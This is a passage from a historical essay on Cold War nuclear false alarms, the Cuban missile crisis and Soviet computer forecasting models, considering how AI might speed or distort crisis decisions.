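Brown's memo weakens Lin's argument that an AI system built to integrate the data would almost certainly have reported an attack in 1979. Lin's argument would hold for a system that read only NORAD's processed data. But the sensors' own feeds contradicted the NORAD display, and software that compared the two could have found the mismatch as quickly as the officers did.

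Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. Afterwards the Air Force set up an offsite test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the administration sent a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Moscow had reason to worry. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

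### The faulty chip, June 1980

Just before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles on their way from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the next half hour from official records that disagree in places. About two minutes after the first signal, SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

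Then SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon after 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and each post's display showed something different.

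The Pentagon's duty officer called a first conference at 2:39, and NORAD declared the information false a minute later, but the alert continued. At 2:49, the duty officer escalated the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference triggers steps to protect the command system, and at 2:51 the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC stood its crews down at 2:58, about 33 minutes after the first signal. Podvig sees no reasonable explanation for the second conference and thinks the officers could have ended the alarm much earlier.

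The probable cause was a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that its lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no screen that showed its outgoing messages, so its staff saw nothing unusual while SAC saw 200 missiles. But Podvig points out that stray 2s can't explain why a display at the reserve post briefly showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

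On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD formally reported within four minutes that there was no attack, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. The crews' response was easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater defended it as a prudent way to protect bombers that would have had only minutes to escape. That defence is weaker for 6 June than for the first night, because by then NORAD knew that its system was producing false warnings.

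To address these weaknesses, NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added error checks and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated describes a quicker measure, a secure telephone line between the posts so that people could talk to each other and overrule a false signal.

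The most famous story from these alarms may be from the same night. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski, who believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, was about a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began before 2:30 a.m. in Washington and Odom later wrote that he had listened to the conference call. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and only the wait for confirmation kept him from alerting the president.

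Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war, but GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right, since many steps separate starting a bomber's engines from ordering it to attack. Odom worried more about the plan that the warning system served. In his memo *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written days after the second alarm, he called for forces and a command system that could absorb a very large attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". This was close to Schelling's remedy of making it safe to wait.

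### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

Soviet ground radars could give leaders about 15 minutes of warning. The Soviet Union had recently added launch-detection satellites to extend this to about 30. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off at the satellite centre south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more.

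Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight that looked like burning rockets to an infrared sensor. The designers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to keep out background light.

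Petrov doubted the alarm for three reasons. He expected a real attack to be massive, so five missiles seemed too few. The system was new and he didn't completely trust it, as WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) reports. Radar operators also told him they had registered no missiles, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*.

Petrov's reasons were not equally good. Soviet leaders feared a strike on their command system as well as an all-out attack, and such a strike might begin with a few missiles, so a small number did not rule out a real attack. The lack of radar detections was strong evidence of a false alarm only once the missiles should have risen into view, roughly halfway through their flight. Petrov's distrust of the satellites was well founded. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his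 time refining the system's programs, and notes that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He knew its faults, as an ordinary duty officer probably would not have.

No rule limited how long Petrov could think, though he knew that every second he took left his leaders less time. Little would have stopped him from confirming the attack. He told the BBC years later that if he had done so, "nobody would have said a word against it". In some accounts he kept the alarm to himself, but Forden and colleagues think the computer may have sent it to the General Staff automatically, because he recalled officers there calling him for more information. If so, his contribution was to tell them it was false.

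Engineers later changed the system to filter out such reflections, and from 1984 another satellite watched the same missile fields from a very different angle. Investigators examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment rushed into service.

### What if Petrov had reported an attack?

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told an interviewer that if Petrov had followed his protocols, any survivors would now be talking about "the great nuclear war of 1983". Sceptics think this gives one officer too much weight. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood between Petrov and a decision. The Soviet Union had also built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. In the 1980s it was moving towards firing while an attack was still in progress, but the sceptics argue that its leaders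 would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In response to a satellite alarm, they would at most have sent a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and the radars would soon have shown that no missiles were coming.

The three higher centres were a weaker safeguard than their number suggests, because their officers would have been judging the same satellite data, now with a trained specialist's confirmation attached. If each centre had an independent 90% chance of catching the error, only one false alarm in a thousand would get past all three, but their judgements would not have been independent. The radars were the only independent check, and they could prevent a mistaken response only if leaders waited for their data.

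In most years they probably would have, but in 1983 it was less certain. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) describes hardliners in the Kremlin who were increasingly convinced that an American attack was coming. NATO was also preparing the exercise Able Archer 83. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on ...". Forden and colleagues write that it is unclear who had authority to launch at the time.

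A report from Petrov probably would not have led straight to a launch, as sceptics argue, but it could still have been dangerous. A preliminary command would have readied Soviet forces at a tense moment. The United States might have noticed and raised its own alert, which Soviet officers could have taken as confirmation of an attack. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American false alarm could set off a similar chain reaction. An official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

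In a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters, Petrov said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment".

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

The last case happened after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Russian warning crews detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

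A Russian officer, apparently describing this launch, told PBS that it took three to five minutes to see that the missile was not coming towards Russia. The crews needed enough time to follow the rocket's path, rather than a second kind of sensor. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms control specialist, told PBS that he doubted the alarm could have led to a launch, because there was only one missile and its path was not clearly towards Russia. But he thought that about five missiles on different paths towards Russia could have led to a mistake, although Petrov had thought five were too few to be a real attack.

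Russia's warning network also had fewer overlapping sensors after the Soviet Union broke up. Five of its eight ground stations were now outside Russia, and a Russian general told PBS that the loss of one in Latvia had left a sector where only satellites could detect a launch. Other stations filled part of the gap.

### What caught each alarm

| | November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | September 1983 | January 1995 |
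|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's report | Mass attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 land-based ones | Five launches from the United States | One rocket rising near Norway |
| Real cause | Simulated attack data | Faulty chip and badly designed test message | Probably sunlight on clouds | Scientific rocket |
| Time | First doubts within a minute; certainty in six to eight | Doubts within minutes; 33 minutes to end the alert | No fixed limit; radar check about 15 minutes into a missile's flight | Three to five minutes to see the rocket's direction |
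| What people checked | Direct satellite and radar feeds | Direct feeds; differences between displays | Number of missiles; radar operators; knowledge of the system | The rocket's path |
| Who decided | Officers in the conference | NORAD and the duty officers | Petrov, and perhaps the officers above him | Russian warning officers |
| How far it went | Ten fighters and the president's command plane took off | Bomber crews started engines; a Pacific command plane took off | Possibly the General Staff | Yeltsin, by his own account |
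| What changed | Separate test facility | New message format, error checks, rule to compare feeds | Filters and a second viewing angle | Little on the public record |
| Main safeguard | Second sensor | Second sensor, with judgement about odd data | One officer's judgement | More time with the same sensor |

The 1983 false alarm best fits the idea that calm officers doubted their machines. In the two American cases, officers mostly trusted one set of machines over another, which they could do because engineers had given them separate lines to the sensors. Their judgement still mattered in June 1980, when they knew what an attack should look like and thought a randomly changing display looked wrong.

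Procedures helped by putting people at several posts in touch with each other, but in June 1980 they also sent crews to their bombers and an aircraft into the air after NORAD had found no sign of an attack. Podvig concludes from this that a human in the loop guarantees very little. Operators with direct evidence that nothing was happening still gave great weight to a display of random numbers, because their checklists assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute and did not cover nonsensical computer output. He therefore thinks the assumptions behind a command system may matter more than whether its computers use AI.

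He does see one way AI could make such an alarm harder to resolve. In 1980, SAC could call NORAD, where officers could look at what the sensors had detected. If the display had shown a sophisticated algorithm's assessment, those officers might not have known how the algorithm reached it. AI could also remove the clues that exposed the faulty chip, because a fused assessment could put the same error, in clear language, on every post's screen.

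### Sagan and Blair on accidents

Officials found these episodes reassuring. After November 1979, Brown told Carter that the system "corrects errors" before they spread dangerously and that new rules had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, disputed this kind of optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms were "normal accidents", failures to be expected in any system so complex, and symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design. Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person using the wrong tape, and so learned less than they should have.

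GAO found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that were inadequate for missile warning, and that NORAD had put off 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. In March 1980, NORAD's commander reported "stringent safeguards" against another alarm like the one in November, but the chip failed and caused another false alarm less than three months later. The safeguards were against stray test data, and nobody had yet asked why a routine line check should look like an attack warning. A White House memo, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, objected to a proposed outside study of the warning system: "There may be some good reasons for a study, but they escape me."

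Sagan's claim that officials were reluctant to learn is less convincing for the years after June 1980. The rule requiring SAC to compare its feeds, for example, would help against many faults besides a bad chip. But new faults kept appearing, and GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

Sagan also argued that the same alarms could have gone much worse at another moment, such as during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. If the Soviet training launch of March 1980 had happened eleven weeks later, during the chip failure, the satellites would have shown real launches while SAC's screen showed 200 missiles. The direct feeds would still have disagreed with NORAD's numbers, but officers would have lost the simplest sign that the alarm was false, which was that the satellites showed no launches.

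Bruce Blair was more concerned than Sagan with what forces would do after a warning. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American planners added an option to launch under attack. Earlier plans had relied more on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Blair's remedy, taking missiles off high alert, would not require changes to the organisations that run the warning system, whereas Sagan's would.

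### The alarms nobody can study

Several of the false alarms that people caught began with other people's mistakes. Someone at NORAD let test data reach a live system, engineers designed a communications line check that looked like an attack warning, and Soviet officials put a satellite network into service too soon. In 1995, radar correctly detected a rocket, but notice of its launch had not been passed on.

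Historians can study only the alarms that the world survived. Suppose that ten alarms each had a 7% chance of ending in nuclear war. About half of possible histories would include no war, and historians in those histories would find that people had caught all ten alarms. They would find the same thing if the chance had been one in a million. Air accident investigators can compare crashes with near misses to learn which safeguards matter, but no false alarm has led to a nuclear war that historians could compare with Petrov's night. Near misses can still reveal weak points, such as the shared message format, but they can't show how often those weak points would have led to war. General George Lee Butler, who took over SAC in 1991, credited the outcome to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention had contributed the most.

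The record of false alarms is also incomplete. The Pentagon censored much of Brown's June 1980 memo to Carter before releasing it, and the public did not know of the 28 May alarm until that memo came out. Petrov's story emerged only years later. The Soviet Union apparently also had a training-tape accident in the 1970s, but little is known about it. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications faults produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of these incidents before June 1980.

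## What slow decisions did and did not do in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy had six days to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba before he told the public, whereas officers facing a false alarm had minutes to work out that no attack was happening. An American U-2 spy plane had photographed launch sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building on the island for nuclear missiles with a range of perhaps 1,100 miles. Kennedy learned of the sites on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

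The crisis is the best available test of the claim that slow decisions kept the peace, because Kennedy secretly recorded his meetings with the advisers later known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. The tapes show what the advisers recommended on the first day, and other records show how their advice changed.

### From an air strike to a blockade

The Joint Chiefs of Staff met at ten o'clock on 16 October, before speaking to Kennedy, and agreed that the United States had to remove the missiles by force. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* record General Seth McKee of the Air Force warning that waiting until the missiles were ready "could touch off nuclear war".

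At the White House later that morning, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that any air strike had to come before the missiles could fire, because some missiles would probably survive it. According to the transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996), he thought a strike would be possible within days or, if essential, "almost literally within a matter of hours". Secretary of State Dean Rusk set out the alternative of alerting the allies and Khrushchev and giving everyone a chance to back down. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon replied that a quick strike was less likely to provoke a Soviet response than a long public build-up. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, objected that bombing the airfields as well as the missiles would kill "an awful lot of people".

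Near the end, the president said, "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning an attack on the missile sites. He left open whether to also attack the airfields or invade Cuba. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) remembered a general feeling that an air strike "could be the only course". He passed his brother a note saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime leader, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor.

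That evening McNamara described a middle course. The United States would blockade further weapons, watch Cuba openly and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. In the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996), he conceded that this course had "some major defects" and expected a purely diplomatic approach to fail. The Chiefs opposed an attack on the missiles alone and wanted perhaps 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. Kennedy told them to prepare for the larger attack but kept the smaller one as an option.

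On 17 October John McCone, the director of the CIA, proposed publicly exposing the missile sites before any attack. According to his memo in the State Department record, he still wanted a "massive surprise strike" if Khrushchev and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, did not act at once. McNamara's view changed much more. On 16 October he had expected diplomacy to achieve nothing. By 20 October, according to the minutes published by the website JFK: The Last Speech as *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), he rejected even an ultimatum backed by the threat of an air attack as too risky. He argued that the missiles would leave Cuba only if Washington offered something in return, such as withdrawing its own missiles from Turkey and Italy. The eventual settlement was close to this.

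### If Kennedy had had to decide within hours

If Kennedy had been forced to decide on the first day, he would probably have ordered an air strike. The tape is strong evidence that he was leaning that way, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also recorded the "certainty" that the United States should at least destroy all the known missiles (Taylor, in *Memorandum for the record, October 16*). It is less certain what Kennedy would have done under a real deadline. He was partly thinking aloud, and when his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked whether he had ruled out diplomacy, the answer was that they would develop both tracks. He might also have shrunk from an air strike if he had had to give the order that afternoon.

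It is harder still to say whether a strike would have led to nuclear war. Rusk said that he and his colleagues had never believed Khrushchev would fight a nuclear war over Cuba. Kennedy replied that they had already been wrong about what Khrushchev was trying to do there. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads had reached Cuba on 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them there. McNamara had said that he would "strongly urge against" an air attack if he saw a warhead beside a working launcher, but nobody on 16 October could tell him whether there were any.

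More time for argument explains Kennedy's restraint better than his past experience does, though new photographs and intelligence estimates also arrived in the days after 16 October. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits his restraint to his combat experience in the Second World War and to the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing by CIA-backed Cuban exiles in 1961. But he'd already had both experiences by 16 October, when he was leaning towards a strike, so they can't be the whole explanation. Brookings also says that almost all his advisers recommended air strikes, which is roughly true of the first day but leaves out McNamara's change of mind.

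Kennedy had this time for several reasons. The U-2 had found the sites early, and the CIA's deputy director thought the sites would need up to two weeks to become fully operational, although one missile might be ready much sooner. Khrushchev did not know that Washington had seen them, and Kennedy's advisers expected the secret to last about a week. The Air Force also needed time to process new photographs, prepare a folder for each mission and brief about 400 pilots. The earliest practical date for the strike was Saturday 20 October, and McNamara told Kennedy that he did not have to decide until 24 hours before it. Kennedy had several days to change his mind partly because military staff work was slow.

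The delay also gave Soviet troops more time to work, and by 27 October they had sent warheads to two of the missile sites. McKee's fear of waiting was therefore reasonable, and an air strike on that day would have been more dangerous than one on 16 October.

### 27 October, hour by hour

By that Saturday SAC was one step below readiness for nuclear war. The timings below come mainly from the journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) and the National Security Archive (2008), which published source documents for his book on the crisis. The time of the Soviet report comes from the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1962).

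| Washington time | What happened | When leaders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Captain Charles Maultsby takes off from Alaska in a U-2 to collect air samples near the North Pole | Neither the White House nor the top of the Pentagon was following the flight |
| Dawn | Soviet troops have nuclear cruise missiles in position 15 miles from the American base at Guantanamo Bay | Washington did not know during the crisis |
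| About 11:20 a.m. | A Soviet missile brings down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over Cuba and kills him | The defence minister's report to Khrushchev is dated 16 hours later |
| 11:59 a.m. | Maultsby, lost, crosses into Soviet airspace | McNamara at 1:41 p.m., Kennedy at 1:45 |
| Evening | The Soviet submarine B-59 surfaces among American warships | Washington did not know how close its captain may have come to using a nuclear torpedo |

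Two Soviet generals in Cuba, Leonid Garbuz and Stepan Grechko, decided to shoot Anderson down because they thought he had photographed their missile positions. They had no time to ask Moscow. Garbuz recalled, in an account published by the National Security Archive, that Grechko tried several times to reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, but could not find him "in the crucial minutes".

The next day the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told Pliyev, code-named Pavlov, that he had been "too hasty" because an agreement was emerging (Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). At 6:30 that evening Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to ground his fighters, in addition to an earlier order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles.

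The shootdown also left Kennedy less time. Late on 27 October Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Robert Kennedy says that the military is demanding that the president "respond to fire with fire". Both leaders had spent eleven days avoiding a first shot, and neither had ordered this one. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* suggests that Anderson's death may nevertheless have helped to avert a nuclear war. It may have frightened both leaders into settling, but no one could have planned on that.

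Maultsby had lost his way because the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, and two American fighters armed with nuclear warheads took off to bring him home. SAC's headquarters could follow him by intercepting Soviet radar reports, and its commander knew of the problem by about 12:30. For a time SAC withheld the details to keep Moscow from learning that SAC could read those reports. McNamara heard only after Maultsby had left Soviet airspace and run out of fuel. When Kennedy heard, he said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word."

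Khrushchev complained the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step" (quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday*, 2010). For most of the flight, Kennedy could not have reassured him even with a perfect connection to Moscow, because nobody had told Kennedy that anything was wrong.

### Did Arkhipov prevent a nuclear attack?

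B-59 was one of four diesel submarines the Soviet Union had sent towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft tracked B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, about the size of grenades, to signal it to surface. The submarine surfaced on the evening of 27 October because its batteries were exhausted.

The testimony that the National Security Archive published in 2022 describes a more confused scene than the popular story, in which three officers vote on whether to fire and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, prevents nuclear war by refusing. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in 2012 that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and thought that war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below quickly because the signalling officer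 and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Arkhipov's own account, in a 1997 talk, is much more guarded. He described planes 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 shells from automatic cannon. He said a captain in that position could have dived on instinct and treated the situation as war. He presented this only as a possibility and did not mention his own role. He avoided the word "nuclear" except when complaining about a newspaper headline.

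American deck logs from 1962 confirm the tracking, the signals and the surfacing. The evidence for Savitsky's order comes from recollections made public from 1995 onwards, and none of the men who described the order saw the exchange on the tower. Savitsky had died by the time of the 1997 talk. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 mentions no such incident. The Archive thinks the commanders meant to keep it secret, but the omission would also be consistent with a less serious event. Memories of that day can also be wrong. In 1975 an American general recalled McNamara shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, which did not yet exist.

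Savitsky probably panicked, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, since several submariners described the order and Arkhipov's hypothetical comes close to confirming it. It is much less certain that B-59 was about to fire. Russian records of the submarine operation could settle more of this, but they were still classified in 2022.

If Ketov was right, a few minutes' delay on a blocked stairway helped protect B-59, as did a second officer who could see what the Americans were doing. Kennedy's days of discussion did not protect the submarine. The blockade gave the two leaders more time, but it also brought American destroyers into contact with submarine crews suffering from extreme heat and equipment breakdowns.

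### Slow letters and the hotline

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote Kennedy a long private letter. He compared the crisis to a rope with a knot of war in it, which would tighten as both men pulled (Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*). If Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, he wrote, the need for Soviet "military specialists" there would disappear. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours later. The embassy's telegram is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time, so translation probably took a little over two hours. Most of the delay came after that, as staff sent, decoded and passed on the text.

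By the time ExComm discussed the letter the next morning, Khrushchev had broadcast a different offer that also required the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which offer he meant. That evening Kennedy replied to the first letter by telegram (Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*), while his brother discussed Turkey privately with Dobrynin. To save time, the White House also gave the telegram's text to the Soviet embassy and the press. When Khrushchev accepted by radio on 28 October, Kennedy answered before the official text arrived and wrote that events had been close to becoming "unmanageable" (Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

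Both governments concluded that they needed a faster connection. The United States proposed one in December 1962, and they signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (Kennedy, 1963) said that an "age of fast-moving events" required quick and dependable communications. The hotline was a pair of teletype terminals, with no telephone. *Memorandum of Understanding* (Aerospace Corporation, 1963) describes a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language. The hotline removed most of the delay in sending a message but still gave the recipient a written text to translate, discuss and reread.

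Faster communication does not always calm a crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to reassure the Soviets, but Premier Alexei Kosygin also used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller warns that speed may be harmful when haste is the danger, or when vagueness would let a leader back down without humiliation. The two letters of October 1962 are a partial example, since the confusion over them worried Kennedy's advisers but also let him choose which offer to answer in public.

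### Which delays could AI shorten?

The missile crisis suggests that time to deliberate helped keep the peace, but not that delay in general did. Days of argument led Kennedy away from an attack that he had favoured at first. The hours that messages spent in transit, or that news spent inside SAC, improved no one's decision and used up time in which leaders could have thought or reassured each other. Local commanders who acted without orders could take away the rest of that time. AI could therefore help by speeding up communication or do harm by cutting deliberation short.

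Faster preparation for an air strike would be the most worrying change. Software that picked targets and wrote the mission folders in an hour could have given Kennedy a finished plan on the afternoon of 16 October, when support for a strike was greatest. Singer, in his AI Frontiers essay, writes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous options of 1962 came up in the first days. A government with a plan in hand could still choose to wait, but preparation would no longer force it to. It might also fear that a rival with the same software would not wait.

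Brookings argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of 1962 might have advised destroying the missiles before they became operational. That is possible, but the Joint Chiefs gave the same advice within hours without AI, so this is a weak argument for preferring human advisers on the first day. An AI adviser could also have prompted officials to consider a blockade earlier, or to consider what would happen if warheads were already in Cuba. Brookings accepts that AI can act as a check on human thinking. Researchers have since used simulated crises to study how language models choose under a deadline.

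Image analysis could have helped more directly. American analysts had photographs of the Soviet warhead bunkers but did not recognise what they were. A good recognition program might have identified them, which by McNamara's own reasoning would have strengthened his case against a strike. But he also wanted any air attack to include nuclear storage sites, so finding the bunkers could have given the Chiefs a better target list.

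Machine translation could have cut the embassy's two hours of translation to minutes, with a human translator checking the passages that mattered. It would not have shortened the larger delay in sending and handling the text. Reducing that delay required something like the hotline. Better software would not have brought Kennedy news of Maultsby much sooner either, because SAC already knew roughly where the plane was and secrecy kept the information from being passed on. An automatic alert to the White House could have helped, but only if officials had agreed beforehand to share intelligence from a secret source.

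For local commanders, the result would depend on how much authority the software had. Garbuz and Grechko at least tried to find Pliyev before they fired. An air-defence system set to engage any intruder would have fired without consulting him. The same technology could also have been set to hold fire until a senior commander released it, a restriction that Malinovsky ordered only the day after they fired. On B-59, a program that could tell practice charges from real ones might have reassured a frightened captain. If its designers had trained it on wartime attacks, it might instead have confirmed his belief that he was under attack.

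## Soviet machines in the decision: the RYAN model and the Perimeter system

By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had given machines some of the work that Kennedy's advisers did by argument in 1962. The KGB, its intelligence and security service, used a computer model to estimate whether an American attack was becoming more likely. A few years later, the armed forces had a partly automatic system, Perimeter, that could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the country's leaders seemed to be dead. Neither used machine learning, but both show that machines were sometimes used in Cold War decisions as well as for surveillance.

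### A score for the balance of power

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest public description of the model. The US government released the review in 2015 with many passages censored. The Board called the model VRYAN. Historians usually write RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and use it for the KGB's whole effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack.

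The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger, so the RYAN model measured strength. It went into use in 1979 with 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves.

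The model fixed American power at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and preferred 70, but by 1984 the Soviet score had dropped to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the politicians that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage of the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of that point. This is weak evidence of a real plan, because the Board found nothing that tied the model to military operations. The Board also could not tell how much the monthly reports influenced the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

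The score was a poor measure of danger. If the Soviet economy shrank, the model would show a greater risk of attack even if Washington's plans had not changed. The score was also a poor guide to whether an attack could succeed. American analysts who ran a similar simulation estimated that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. A planner would call that a failure, but about 1,500 warheads would still be enough to make the attack suicidal. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and it seemed to turn a confusing question into a number.

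Accounts differ on how advanced the computing was. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, placed a large model of this kind in the defence ministry, not the KGB. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, visited the Stasi, the East German security service. According to the *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), written by the East German spy chief Markus Wolf, the KGB was still revising its plans to buy technology that could evaluate incoming reports in real time. Shapkin also warned, from Soviet experience, that badly designed computer projects might never work. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, attributes this warning to Wolf, as a jibe at Soviet computing, but Wolf's note attributes it to Shapkin. By then the KGB was probably calculating its balance-of-power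 score, while people still did most of the judging of agents' reports.

### How the KGB's orders produced alarm

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their "main objective" was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech quoted in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. In February 1983 the London station received orders by telegram to check stocks in blood banks, watch the people who would make nuclear decisions and keep track of the heads of churches and banks. Other orders covered the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

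A later KGB catalogue contained 292 indicators. Schaefer and colleagues find the full list more rational than the excerpts Gordievsky had published. The full list included, for example, the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. But with so many indicators, some will appear by coincidence. The Stasi thought it could cover 226 of them to some degree. If each of those had a 5% chance of appearing in any month for an innocent reason, about eleven would appear per month on average.

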